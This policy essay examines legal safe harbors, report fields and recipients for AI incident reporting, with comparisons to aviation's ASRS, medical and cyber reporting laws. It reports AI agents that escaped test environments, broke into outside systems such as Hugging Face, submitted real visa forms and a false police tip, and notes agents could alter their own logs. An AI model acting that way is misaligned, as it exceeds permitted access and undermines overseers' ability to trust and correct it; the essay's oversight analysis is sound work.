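A voluntary channel for reporting near misses works only if people are willing to use it. An engineer who describes a failure frankly can lose her job or help someone sue her employer. Lawmakers in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have therefore offered legal protection to people who report. Each kind of protection reassures different people and takes something away from regulators, courts or victims.

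### Whose fear does each protection remove?

| Protection | What it does | Whose fear it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The recipient knows who reported but doesn't tell the public | A company that fears bad press | The recipient may act on the report |
| Anonymity | Nobody can connect the report to its source | A worker who doesn't trust the recipient | Investigators can't ask follow-up questions |
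| Immunity from penalty | The regulator waives some punishments | Anyone who fears a fine or the loss of a license | Victims can still sue |
| Evidentiary privilege | Courts can't demand the report or admit it as evidence | A company that fears lawsuits | Regulators can still impose penalties |
| Protection from retaliation | The employer may not punish the reporter | An employee who fears for her job | The company still has its own reasons for silence |

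A safe harbor, a rule that shields those who report from some penalties or liability, can combine several of these.

Confidentiality also depends on computer security, because a government database of AI agents' weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts on reporting security incidents involving AI agents. The experts warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system.

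### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

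The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next spring and offered to waive penalties for people who used it. After six months it had received no reports, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the pilots' association AOPA with Linda Connell, who directed the program's successor. Pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) adds that pilots remembered an earlier FAA study of near collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data.

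The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. The FAA turned to NASA, which had researchers studying human error and no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA running it. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). Eisenbraun cites testimony that the number of reports rose about tenfold under NASA. A tenfold rise is inconsistent with Connell's figure of zero for the earlier program, but both accounts describe a large increase.

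Besides the change of recipient, the FAA also won the backing of pilots' and controllers' organizations, and Connell recalls that its deputy administrator insisted on making the immunity "really strong". We can't tell from this episode how much each change contributed, but it suggests that waiving penalties achieves little if people distrust whoever receives their reports.

An earlier program suggests that immunity matters too. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA collected reports of near collisions and at first promised immunity to those who filed them. Eisenbraun writes that after the FAA withdrew the promise, reports fell so much that it abandoned the program.

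NASA protects reporters by removing their identities from its records. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst may call to clarify something, after which NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. Staff also remove anything else that could identify the people involved and destroy the original, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains. A report is therefore confidential for a short time, while analysts can ask questions, and then becomes anonymous, leaving NASA with almost no identifying information to hand over.

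### How the waiver works

Suppose a pilot accidentally descends below her assigned altitude on June 1, and a controller tells the FAA. She reports the mistake to NASA on June 8. The FAA can't see her report or use it against her, but it can investigate using the controller's account and find that she broke the rules. She then shows the FAA the stamped strip that proves she filed the report, and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension.

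FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for this waiver:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

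The waiver removes the penalty but not the finding, so the pilot in the example could not use the waiver again for five years. NASA also forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. The FAA states that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

The first condition is harder to apply than it looks. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court held that an inadvertent act is one that doesn't result from a purposeful choice. Someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if she never meant it to fall. Rotor & Wing International describes the case as long the "gold standard" on the question.

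Many AI incidents are unintended results of deliberate choices. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, but it chose to switch off their safety filters for the test. Under the court's reading, a regulator could refuse to waive a penalty because of that choice. If an AI safe harbor used the same wording, developers might not know whether it covered them until after they had reported.

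### What immunity cost the FAA

In its first three years, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gave immunity to everyone involved in a reported event, not just the person who filed the report. In 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond tried to abolish this immunity. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and lost another 116 because of immunity, about a quarter of the total. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

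John Burton, the congressman who led the hearings, disputed the count. He said that about 28% of the lost cases failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. If both percentages apply to the 116 cases, the waiver accounted for about 37 of them.

Even by Bond's count, the FAA lost few cases compared with the number of reports it gained. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days, or roughly 8,200 by the end of 1977, which is about 70 for each of the 116 cases lost. This comparison understates the loss because the 116 cases involved only airline pilots, while the reports came from all kinds of aviation workers. It also omits any violations that pilots committed because they expected to escape punishment, which nobody could count.

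As a compromise, the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who files, denied it to repeat violators and began recording violations even when it imposed no penalty. ASRS still received 106,087 reports in 2023, although critics had feared that weaker immunity would stop people from filing them. A protection can evidently have firm limits and still attract reports, provided people know the limits in advance.

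### What two million reports can't show

ASRS has collected more than 2.3 million reports, but neither NASA nor the FAA treats them as a measure of how often things go wrong. *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. FAA guidance warns that awareness of the system and motivation to report vary between groups, and that some people file mainly to reduce their own blame. It concludes that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". NASA also tells readers of the report sets it publishes not to infer from them how common a problem is.

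Although flying had not become safer, the yearly number of reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

The waiver also affects the data. It covers only the person who files, so two pilots in the same cockpit each have a reason to report the same event, and NASA has to combine their reports into one record. Connell estimates that 42% of reports don't involve rule-breaking, so many people file without needing immunity. But the waiver gives those people no extra reason to file, so rule violations probably make up a larger share of reports than of all hazards. Analysts then select about 7% of reports for the public database.

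The reports are much better at revealing particular hazards. In one early case, controllers at Las Vegas assigned a pilot an altitude of 3,500 feet on a moonless night, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The report was the second of its kind, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. Two candid reports were enough to identify the hazard, and the agencies didn't need to know how many similar incidents had gone unreported.

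A penalty waiver would also be a weaker incentive in an AI version of ASRS if companies filed the reports. NASA notes that ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses. Pilots lose income when their licenses are suspended, so avoiding a suspension is worth an hour of paperwork. A waiver of California's $1 million maximum penalty would matter much less to a large AI developer. Its lawyers are more likely to worry about lawsuits, which the FAA's waiver does not address.

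### Protections in medicine, European aviation and cybersecurity

Three later laws offer protections closer to what a company might want. The table compares them with ASRS.

| System | Who reports | Is reporting compulsory? | Main protection | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (1976) | Individuals | No | Anonymity and a waiver of penalties | Crimes, accidents, deliberate acts, late reports |
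| US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Hospitals and other providers | No | Privilege for safety analyses | Medical records, records kept for other purposes, some criminal cases |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Aviation workers and their employers | Yes, for listed events | Limits on punishment by employers and governments | Willful misconduct, gross disregard of an obvious risk |
| CIRCIA (2022), not yet in effect | Operators of critical infrastructure | Yes | Limits on use of the report in court and by regulators | Companies that fail to report |

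The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act addresses hospitals' fear of malpractice suits. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to an approved patient safety organization, which compares cases from many hospitals. Courts generally can't admit that analysis as evidence or order the hospital to produce it. The act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees who report in good faith. The protection for analyses doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what treatment she received.

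The boundary between the two has caused disputes. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's supreme court held that a hospital could not use the act to withhold information that state rules required it to record in incident reports. If the privilege covered every compulsory report, a hospital could withhold its only account of an event from the patient, but if it covered none, the hospital would have reason to keep those reports brief. A common solution is to protect the analysis of why an event happened while leaving the facts open to disclosure.

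EU Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory reporting of aviation incidents with protection for the people who report them. Pilots, engineers and controllers must report listed events within 72 hours, and their employers then have another 72 hours to inform the national authority. Employers may not penalize workers for what they report. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learn of only from the report, although national criminal law still applies. The protections don't cover gross disregard of an obvious risk, so someone has to decide which mistakes were honest, and workers have to trust that person.

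CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, protects companies rather than individuals. It keeps reports out of court and bars regulators from punishing a company based solely on information from its report. If a company doesn't report, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can subpoena it and give the information to regulators or prosecutors.

Nobody knows yet how well this will work. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to complete the rule that puts the law into effect. It sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once in force, the rule will give companies 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report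 to CISA, but other organizations can report voluntarily and ask CISA to keep their reports confidential.

A separate law protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, but it needs periodic renewal. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to extend it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). A company has less reason to build a reporting process around a protection that may soon expire.

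### When lawyers run the investigation

When companies have no clear legal protection, they improvise one, which can leave everybody worse off. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that breached companies often let outside lawyers direct the investigation, because communications with a lawyer may be privileged while an engineer's report usually is not.

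To preserve that privilege, lawyers restrict what investigators write and who can read it. They often tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements, and they limit how far the findings circulate, even within the breached company. They also refuse to share written findings with insurers and regulators, because sharing a document can end its privilege. Increasingly, they ask investigators not to write a final report. Court rulings had given them reason to worry. In 2020, for example, a judge ordered the bank Capital One to give its forensic report to customers who were suing it.

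The interviews can't show how often this happens, and some participants had a stake in the answer, since investigators lose work and influence when lawyers take over. But the finding matters for AI because it concerns what companies record as well as what they disclose, and a regulator who can demand a hidden document still can't recover an analysis that nobody wrote down.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping a company's breach investigation confidential whether or not lawyers direct it. In return, the company would have to disclose specified forensic evidence. Under such a rule, an AI developer could let its engineers write a full account of why an agent escaped, and a court could still obtain the logs of what the agent did.

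### What protects an AI report today?

State laws on frontier AI mainly offer confidentiality. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so journalists and competitors cannot get them from the state. The exemption alone does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy, or the state from using the report to seek a penalty.

Removing names from incident reports would add little protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, so a reader who knows the industry could often guess which one had a particular accident. Pilots who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are harder to identify because there are many thousands of them.

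California's SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation, but which employees it covers depends on what they report. According to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, any employee is protected when reporting that a company is violating the law or misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risks. Only employees responsible for addressing critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Contractors might qualify, but a lawyer would have to argue the point.

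These limits leave out many of the events a regulator would want to study. Whistleblower protection that depends on a narrow definition of an incident has the same gaps as the definition. Suppose an engineer outside OpenAI's safety team had told California about the Hugging Face attack. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, so the company would not have broken SB 53's reporting rule just by staying silent. To get the law's protection, the engineer would have had to show that OpenAI had misled people or broken another part of the law.

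Outside evaluators have less protection. Lawmakers removed them from the bill's whistleblower section shortly before it passed, and Ganz and Koch point out that nondisclosure agreements can stop them from going to a regulator even when a developer ignores their warnings. Winshell (2025) also reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Losing evaluators' reports is serious because they see several companies' models and may notice failures that a developer would rather not record.

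Legal protection also does little for people who expect officials to ignore them. Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative surveyed employees of frontier laboratories, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People willing to answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually skeptical, but California's attorney general evidently saw a need for more knowledge and announced plans to hire an AI expert. ASRS, by contrast, issued 130 alerts in its first quarter and learned that somebody was acting on 70 of them, which gave pilots a reason to think reporting was worthwhile.

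### Would a safe harbor shield negligence?

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors for AI developers that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system, while penalizing those that misreport negligently or deliberately. For a voluntary system, it suggests that developers pay a deposit that is refunded gradually as they take part in good faith.

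Critics worry that such a deal would let careless companies escape punishment by filing reports. Bond made a similar complaint about pilots, telling an audience that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another". The Institute for Security and Technology wants liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, to give developers a stronger reason to meet their other obligations. Victims would also be worse off if the best evidence of what went wrong were in a document that no court could see.

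Supporters can reply that protection only needs to cover the report. Courts could still obtain the underlying facts, as they can obtain a patient's medical record. This works well in aviation and medicine because much of the evidence exists outside the report. Controllers, radar systems and flight recorders also capture a pilot's mistake, and an injured patient knows which hospital treated her.

The reply is weaker for AI, where the developer may hold the only record. The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone notices that something went wrong. Anthropic found its fourth break-in about eight months after it happened. If it had kept its transcripts for only six months, neither the company nor a court would have had anything to find. Keeping the facts available therefore requires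 a duty to preserve records for longer.

Victims also have to know that there is something to ask for, and a rejected loan applicant may not know that an AI system was involved. If the developer reported the failure only to a regulator that keeps reports confidential, the applicant would have no practical way to use the right to sue over the underlying facts. Legislators could fix this by giving the safe harbor only to companies that also notify the people they harmed.

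The other common safeguard is to withdraw protection from companies that conceal an event or report it late. Its effect depends on how likely outsiders are to discover the event. Ignoring reputation and conscience, a company is better off reporting if:

cost of reporting < probability of exposure × cost if exposed after concealing

Suppose reporting a failure would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits, and concealing it would cost $20 million if someone found out. The second row below adds a privilege for the report, and the third also adds a heavier penalty for concealment.

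| Rules | Cost of reporting | Cost if exposed after concealing | Reporting is cheaper if the probability of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Privilege for the report | $2 million | $20 million | 10% |
| Privilege and a heavier penalty | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why protection and punishment work better together, and why the deadline for keeping the privilege should not run from the date of the event. A company that discovered a failure after that deadline would already have lost the privilege, so reporting would again cost it $5 million. The FAA avoids much of this problem by counting the 10 days from when a person knew or should have known of a violation. The "should have known" standard also denies the waiver to people who deliberately avoided finding out.

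If an event stays inside a developer's systems, the probability of exposure may be close to zero. At 1%, concealment in the third row would cost an average of $400,000, far less than the $2 million cost of reporting. A more generous privilege could close that gap only by taking more evidence away from victims. Raising the probability of exposure would narrow the gap without doing so, and employees and outside evaluators who can safely speak up are among the few people able to raise it.

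## What should an AI incident report contain?

A candid report is of little use if it leaves out what an investigator needs to know. California's SB 53 requires only four brief items, which a developer could truthfully supply in one paragraph without naming the model or the safeguard that failed.

### What existing forms ask for

When organizations record different facts about similar events, nobody can combine their data. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. They saw the same problem in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which mostly collect different information about each case.

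Sidhu and colleagues compare three sets of fields for AI incidents: the European Commission's template for serious incidents, the OECD's common reporting framework, and the components that Dixon and Frase later proposed for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They also drafted their own template. The table adds SB 53. A dash means the comparison mentions no such field.

| Field | SB 53 | European Commission | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
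|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System version | No | Software and firmware versions, serial or batch number | — | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Model name and version |
| Autonomy and permissions | No | — | Autonomy, usage context and rights | — | Autonomy and connected tools (optional) |
| Safeguards in force | No | — | — | — | Known safeguards (optional) |
| Dates | Incident | Start, detection and end | Timeline | Timeline | Start, detection and end |
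| Severity | Only as a reason the incident qualifies | Types and severity of harm, mainly to users | Types and severity of harm, and which groups it affected | Types and severity of harm, how often it occurs and whether anyone can repair it | Types of harm; number of people affected and economic damage (optional) |
| Cause | No | Likely cause at first, root cause in the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, in detailed categories | Detailed categories | Suspected contributing factors |
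| Amount of use | No | — | — | — | No |

The Commission's fields suit physical products better than AI agents. A batch number identifies a faulty device, but it doesn't help if a developer changes a model's instructions. The focus on users is also too narrow, because the organizations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had not asked the agents to do anything.

The most serious omission is whether safeguards were running. Anthropic writes that when its models broke into outside systems during testing, they lacked defenses that its public products have, such as classifiers that detect cyberattacks. Someone who read a report without that detail might conclude that the classifiers had failed, when they weren't running.

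None of the forms appears to record how much the AI system was used, and nobody can calculate an incident rate without that figure. Usage is measured over a period rather than for a single incident, so it may belong in a separate regular filing.

A longer form also has to suit the person filling it in. SB 53 requires a single reporting mechanism for developers and members of the public. A police officer who receives a false tip from an AI agent can't be expected to know the model's version. Regulators could require the technical fields only from developers and ask everyone else what they saw, when they saw it, and which system was involved.

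### A warning from medical devices

Adding fields to a report form does not guarantee that people will fill them in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report many of these events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues studied MAUDE reports on devices that use AI. They found that important information was often missing and that a few devices accounted for most of the reports.

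Blank fields create the same kind of uncertainty as unreported events. If only 60 of 100 reports include a cause, and 30 of those list a configuration error, the true share of configuration errors could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Even when every field is complete, incident reports can mislead analysts if most of them concern one device. Suppose one device accounts for 900 of 1,000 reports, and 80% of its reports involve false alarms, compared with 10% of the reports on all other devices. False alarms would then make up 73% of the total, and a careless reader could conclude that they are the typical failure of medical AI.

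Regulators can reduce the first problem by not accepting blank fields. Sidhu and colleagues' template requires reporters to mark each date, and some measures of impact, as known, estimated or unknown. Adding "withheld" as a fourth option would help distinguish developers that don't know which model version was running from those that won't disclose it. Regulators could then publish the share of answers in each field that were known, estimated, unknown or withheld. To deal with concentration, they could publish results with and without the most frequently reported systems.

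### Coded fields and narrative

Cybersecurity researchers widely use VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, to turn incidents into data they can count. It provides standard codes for who acted, what they did, which asset they affected, and whether they compromised its confidentiality, integrity or availability. If two companies use the codes in the same way, an analyst can count their incidents together without rereading every account.

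But coded fields can describe only what their designers expected. VERIS traditionally divides the people behind an incident into outsiders, insiders and business partners. An AI agent that breaks into another company without being told to doesn't clearly fit any of these groups. Similarly, Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification based on the AI methods used before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the categories solves that problem but makes it harder to compare new incidents with old ones.

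A written narrative lets analysts recode old reports when categories change. Suppose a regulator creates a category in 2027 for agents that used a real website instead of a practice copy. She can search the narratives in the 2026 reports for earlier cases. If those reports contained only codes, the failure would seem to have begun in 2027.

Open questions without guidance can produce vague narratives, and a company can slip its preferred explanation into the description. In their template, Sidhu and colleagues therefore ask reporters to describe what the system visibly did and to leave causes for a separate field.

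Narratives can also expose confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardized reports avoid them and use categories broad enough for each to contain many reports, citing VERIS as an example. But there are so few frontier developers that even coded reports may be easy to identify. Six fields with five options each allow 15,625 combinations. If the answers were spread evenly, nearly all of 200 reports would have a unique combination, and a competitor who knew a few facts about an incident could find its report and learn the rest.

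The best compromise is to collect both codes and narratives but publish only some of that information. Regulators could release broad codes for every incident and edited narratives of the most instructive cases, keeping the full narratives for their own analysts. Two people should also independently code a sample of the reports, since people often classify the same incident differently. If they agree on the type of harm 95% of the time but on the cause only 60% of the time, readers will know that the figures on harm are more reliable than those on cause.

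### What AI agents add

An agent's failure can develop over hundreds of steps, as it reads web pages, uses tools and passes work to other agents, whereas a chatbot's failure may consist of one question and one bad answer. Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements that a report on a security incident involving an agent should document. They wrote the list for attacks on agents, but note that much of it could also apply when an agent causes the incident.

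A report should distinguish what an agent could do from what it did. It should list the tools available to the agent and the ones it used, along with the autonomy its designers allowed and the autonomy it exercised. For example, if an agent published private data, investigators should look at the review process if an employee clicked "approve", and at the agent's permissions if it acted without asking anyone. The comparison can also reveal permissions that the agent never needed, a common problem with phone apps.

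Developers need to record the model's name and version, along with the exact instructions and settings in force at the time, because the same model can behave differently with new instructions or tools. They also need a dated history of changes so that investigators can check whether a failure began after an update.

The instructions also affect how an event is classified, because the NIST, NSA and CISA definition of a control incident covers only uninstructed actions. Investigators can't tell from the action alone whether someone instructed it, so they need the operator's instructions and everything the agent read before acting.

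It can also be hard to tell which agent took an action. Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a trip, and that agent passes the payment to a second agent that uses the employee's login. The bank's records will show only the employee. A report needs to identify the agent that acted, whose credentials it used, and the chain of people and agents that gave it the task. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week after the agents escaped to recognize that its own test was responsible, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

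Raw logs don't always make clear what an agent did. A log may record where on a web page an agent clicked, but not that the click pressed "submit". Developers should translate such entries into descriptions of what the agent did, but keep the originals in case the translation is wrong.

### Preserving evidence

Most logs of an agent's work should stay out of the report because they may contain personal data, trade secrets and passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company to force it to disclose confidential information in an incident report. They distinguish the evidence a company needs to keep from the smaller amount it needs to disclose. The report could instead list which logs exist, who holds them, what period they cover and when the company plans to delete them.

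The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it doesn't say which fields to log for an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or the delegation of tasks. A company could therefore comply with the Act and still be unable to reconstruct an incident.

The logs also need protection from the agent, which could alter them if someone had programmed or compromised it to do so. Developers can store the logs where the agent has no permission to write. They could also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs in the first report. This is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different code. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered the logs since the report, but not whether the logs were complete when it was calculated.

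### Why the first cause should be provisional

The explanation for an incident can change as the investigation continues, as it did with the break-ins by Anthropic's models. In July, the company said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios. That explained how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they attacked them.

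By September, Anthropic had examined the models' reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that one model, Mythos 5, had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. The two causes need different remedies. Developers can fix the first by disconnecting the test environment, but the second could recur wherever a model wrongly concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

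Even the later explanation is uncertain. Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 case and tested two newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. This time it was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

An initial report should therefore allow several suspected causes, including "unknown", and mark them as provisional. A form that accepted only one cause might have permanently recorded Anthropic's break-ins as configuration errors. For this reason, it makes sense for the Commission to leave the root cause to the final report, provided the company has to file one. Under SB 53, a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more, but does not have to.

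Without such a duty, outsiders have to ask for the missing details. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to a report with a complete timeline, the results of its experiments on the models' behavior and the full findings of METR's independent review of the incidents. They objected that the company had been unwilling to provide information they had already requested.

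### Linking reports about the same event

One event can generate many reports. Several accounts can correct one another, but only if analysts can tell that they describe the same thing.

Anthropic's July disclosure shows how easily such links can go wrong. In the AI Incident Database (2026), record 1627 names Claude Opus 4.7 and record 1629 concerns an internal research model. Each has 16 news reports attached, but some articles appear in both, so adding the totals would count those articles twice. Both records also give July 30, the day of the disclosure, as the incident date, although the letter from Congress places the internal model's incident in June.

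Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving an initial report give it an identification number, which the reporter would use in later filings. This links one reporter's filings, but a victim and a developer may report the same event without knowing about each other. The regulator would have to match their reports by the time of the event and the system affected, then give them a shared event number. A second number could group separate events that came to light in the same disclosure or had the same cause. When a report is amended, the record should keep earlier versions so that readers can see what the company first believed.

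The form should also record how someone detected the event. Sidhu and colleagues' template records the time of detection but not the method, whereas VERIS has a code for the discovery method. If outsiders discovered eight of a company's ten reported incidents, its own monitoring is probably weak, even if it files reports promptly.

A second detection field should record what prompted the search. Anthropic found its break-ins by reviewing transcripts, but it began that review in response to OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, so its routine checks had missed them. A report that listed only the transcript review would make Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was.

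### A specimen report

Public accounts of Anthropic's visa-form incident give enough information to fill in part of a report. Anthropic didn't name the agency, but The New York Times identified it as the State Department, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). The other details come mainly from two secondhand accounts, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) and Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). "Unknown" means the accounts cited here don't give the information, though Anthropic may have given it to the government.

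| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Known |
| Model and version | A different model from the one that sent the false police tip | Mostly unknown |
| Exact instructions | — | Unknown |
| Setting | An evaluation with access to the live web | Known |
| Other permissions, and any human approval | — | Unknown |
| Safeguards in force | — | Unknown |
| What the system did | Submitted 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas on the real website | Known |
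| Dates of the event | One application in May 2026 and 19 in August | Known to the month |
| Date of detection | Between August and early October | Estimated |
| Date officials learned of it | Early October | Approximate |
| Date of public disclosure | October 9 | Known |
| How Anthropic detected it | A review of transcripts | Known |
| What prompted the review | — | Unknown |
| Severity | The department had processed none of the applications | Known |
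| Use of real people's data | — | Unknown |
| Suspected cause | Practice environments failed to load, and the model carried on instead of stopping | Provisional |
| Amount of use | — | Unknown |
| Corrective action | Tighter limits on live web access during evaluations, and changes to training | Known, but not the dates |
| Related events | The false police tip | Known |

Anyone could use these news articles to supply most of what SB 53 requires, except the reason the incident qualifies, because the incident probably doesn't qualify. The missing entries are mainly those another developer would need to prevent a similar failure.

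The model submitted 19 of the 20 applications at least two months after the first, so earlier detection might have prevented nearly all of them. This is a good reason to group the applications as one incident with 20 dated occurrences. Readers could then see both the gap and the repetition, which they couldn't do from a single incident date or 20 unconnected records.

The case also exposes a problem with Sidhu and colleagues' template, which they designed for systems already in use. The template requires reporters to select a type of harm but has no option for "none", so Anthropic would have to choose "other" for an event with no apparent victim. Its list of intended uses also leaves out testing.

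The most important missing entry is the model's exact instructions. In Cross's account, the model submitted the applications after the practice environments failed. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, describes what appears to be the same case, saying the model submitted forms "instead of stopping before submission". If Anthropic had told the model to use only the practice copy, the model broke its instructions when it opened the real form. If it was allowed to use the real website as long as it didn't submit anything, it broke them only when it submitted the form. The first case would call for blocking access to outside websites, while the second could call for a safeguard on the submit button.

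## Who should receive, investigate and publish the reports?

Only Anthropic could fill in most of the blanks in the visa-form report, so whoever received the answers would have to trust them or find a way to check them. Companies also write reports differently depending on who will read them and what those readers can do in response.

### One system or several?

Wei and Heim compared seven design choices across reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. The table, based on their findings, shows how those choices tend to differ between systems that hold companies accountable and systems that help an industry learn.

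| Design choice | For accountability | For learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Correct or punish those responsible | Prevent similar failures |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies and the public, to a regulator | Companies or employees, often to an agency that can't punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk developed | Usually serious harm | Near misses and hazards too |
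| Compulsory or voluntary | Usually compulsory | Usually voluntary |
| Is the reporter identifiable? | Companies usually are | Often confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Audits and penalties | Analysis and shared lessons |

A single system with both goals would face a conflict on most rows of the table, which is why such systems are rare. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems. The FAA, for example, has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers, alongside compulsory accident reports. Wei and Heim's comparison also has a selection problem, because they chose industries with well-established reporting. Their cases can show how such systems work, but not whether reporting made those industries safer.

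### What each recipient is likely to hear

| Recipient | Likely to hear about | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator that can impose penalties | Harm the law clearly covers, in lawyers' wording | Doubtful cases, near misses and frank accounts of causes |
| Government body that can't punish | Mistakes, near misses and probable causes | Failures at companies that don't take part |
| Industry exchange | Attack methods, model weaknesses and dangerous capabilities | Failures that members would rather hide from competitors |

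Regulators can require companies to report failures. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in one large FDA database came from manufacturers that were legally required to report. But a regulator may not want to hear about failures that make its own oversight look poor, and members of the public may not think to contact it. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. An AI regulator could receive more complaints from the public by requiring developers to forward the serious ones.

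California sends reports to its emergency agency, which partly separates the recipient from the enforcer. But under the law as published by Counsel Stack, either that agency or the attorney general may pass a report on to other officials. Illinois sends reports to its attorney general from the start. In both states, a developer's lawyers have reason to write as if a prosecutor will read the report.

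The main industry exchange belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Six companies take part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

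- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and autonomy

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The attack on Hugging Face might count as evidence of a dangerous capability, but the categories mostly describe what models can do and what people might do to them, so they don't provide a record of when a developer lost control.

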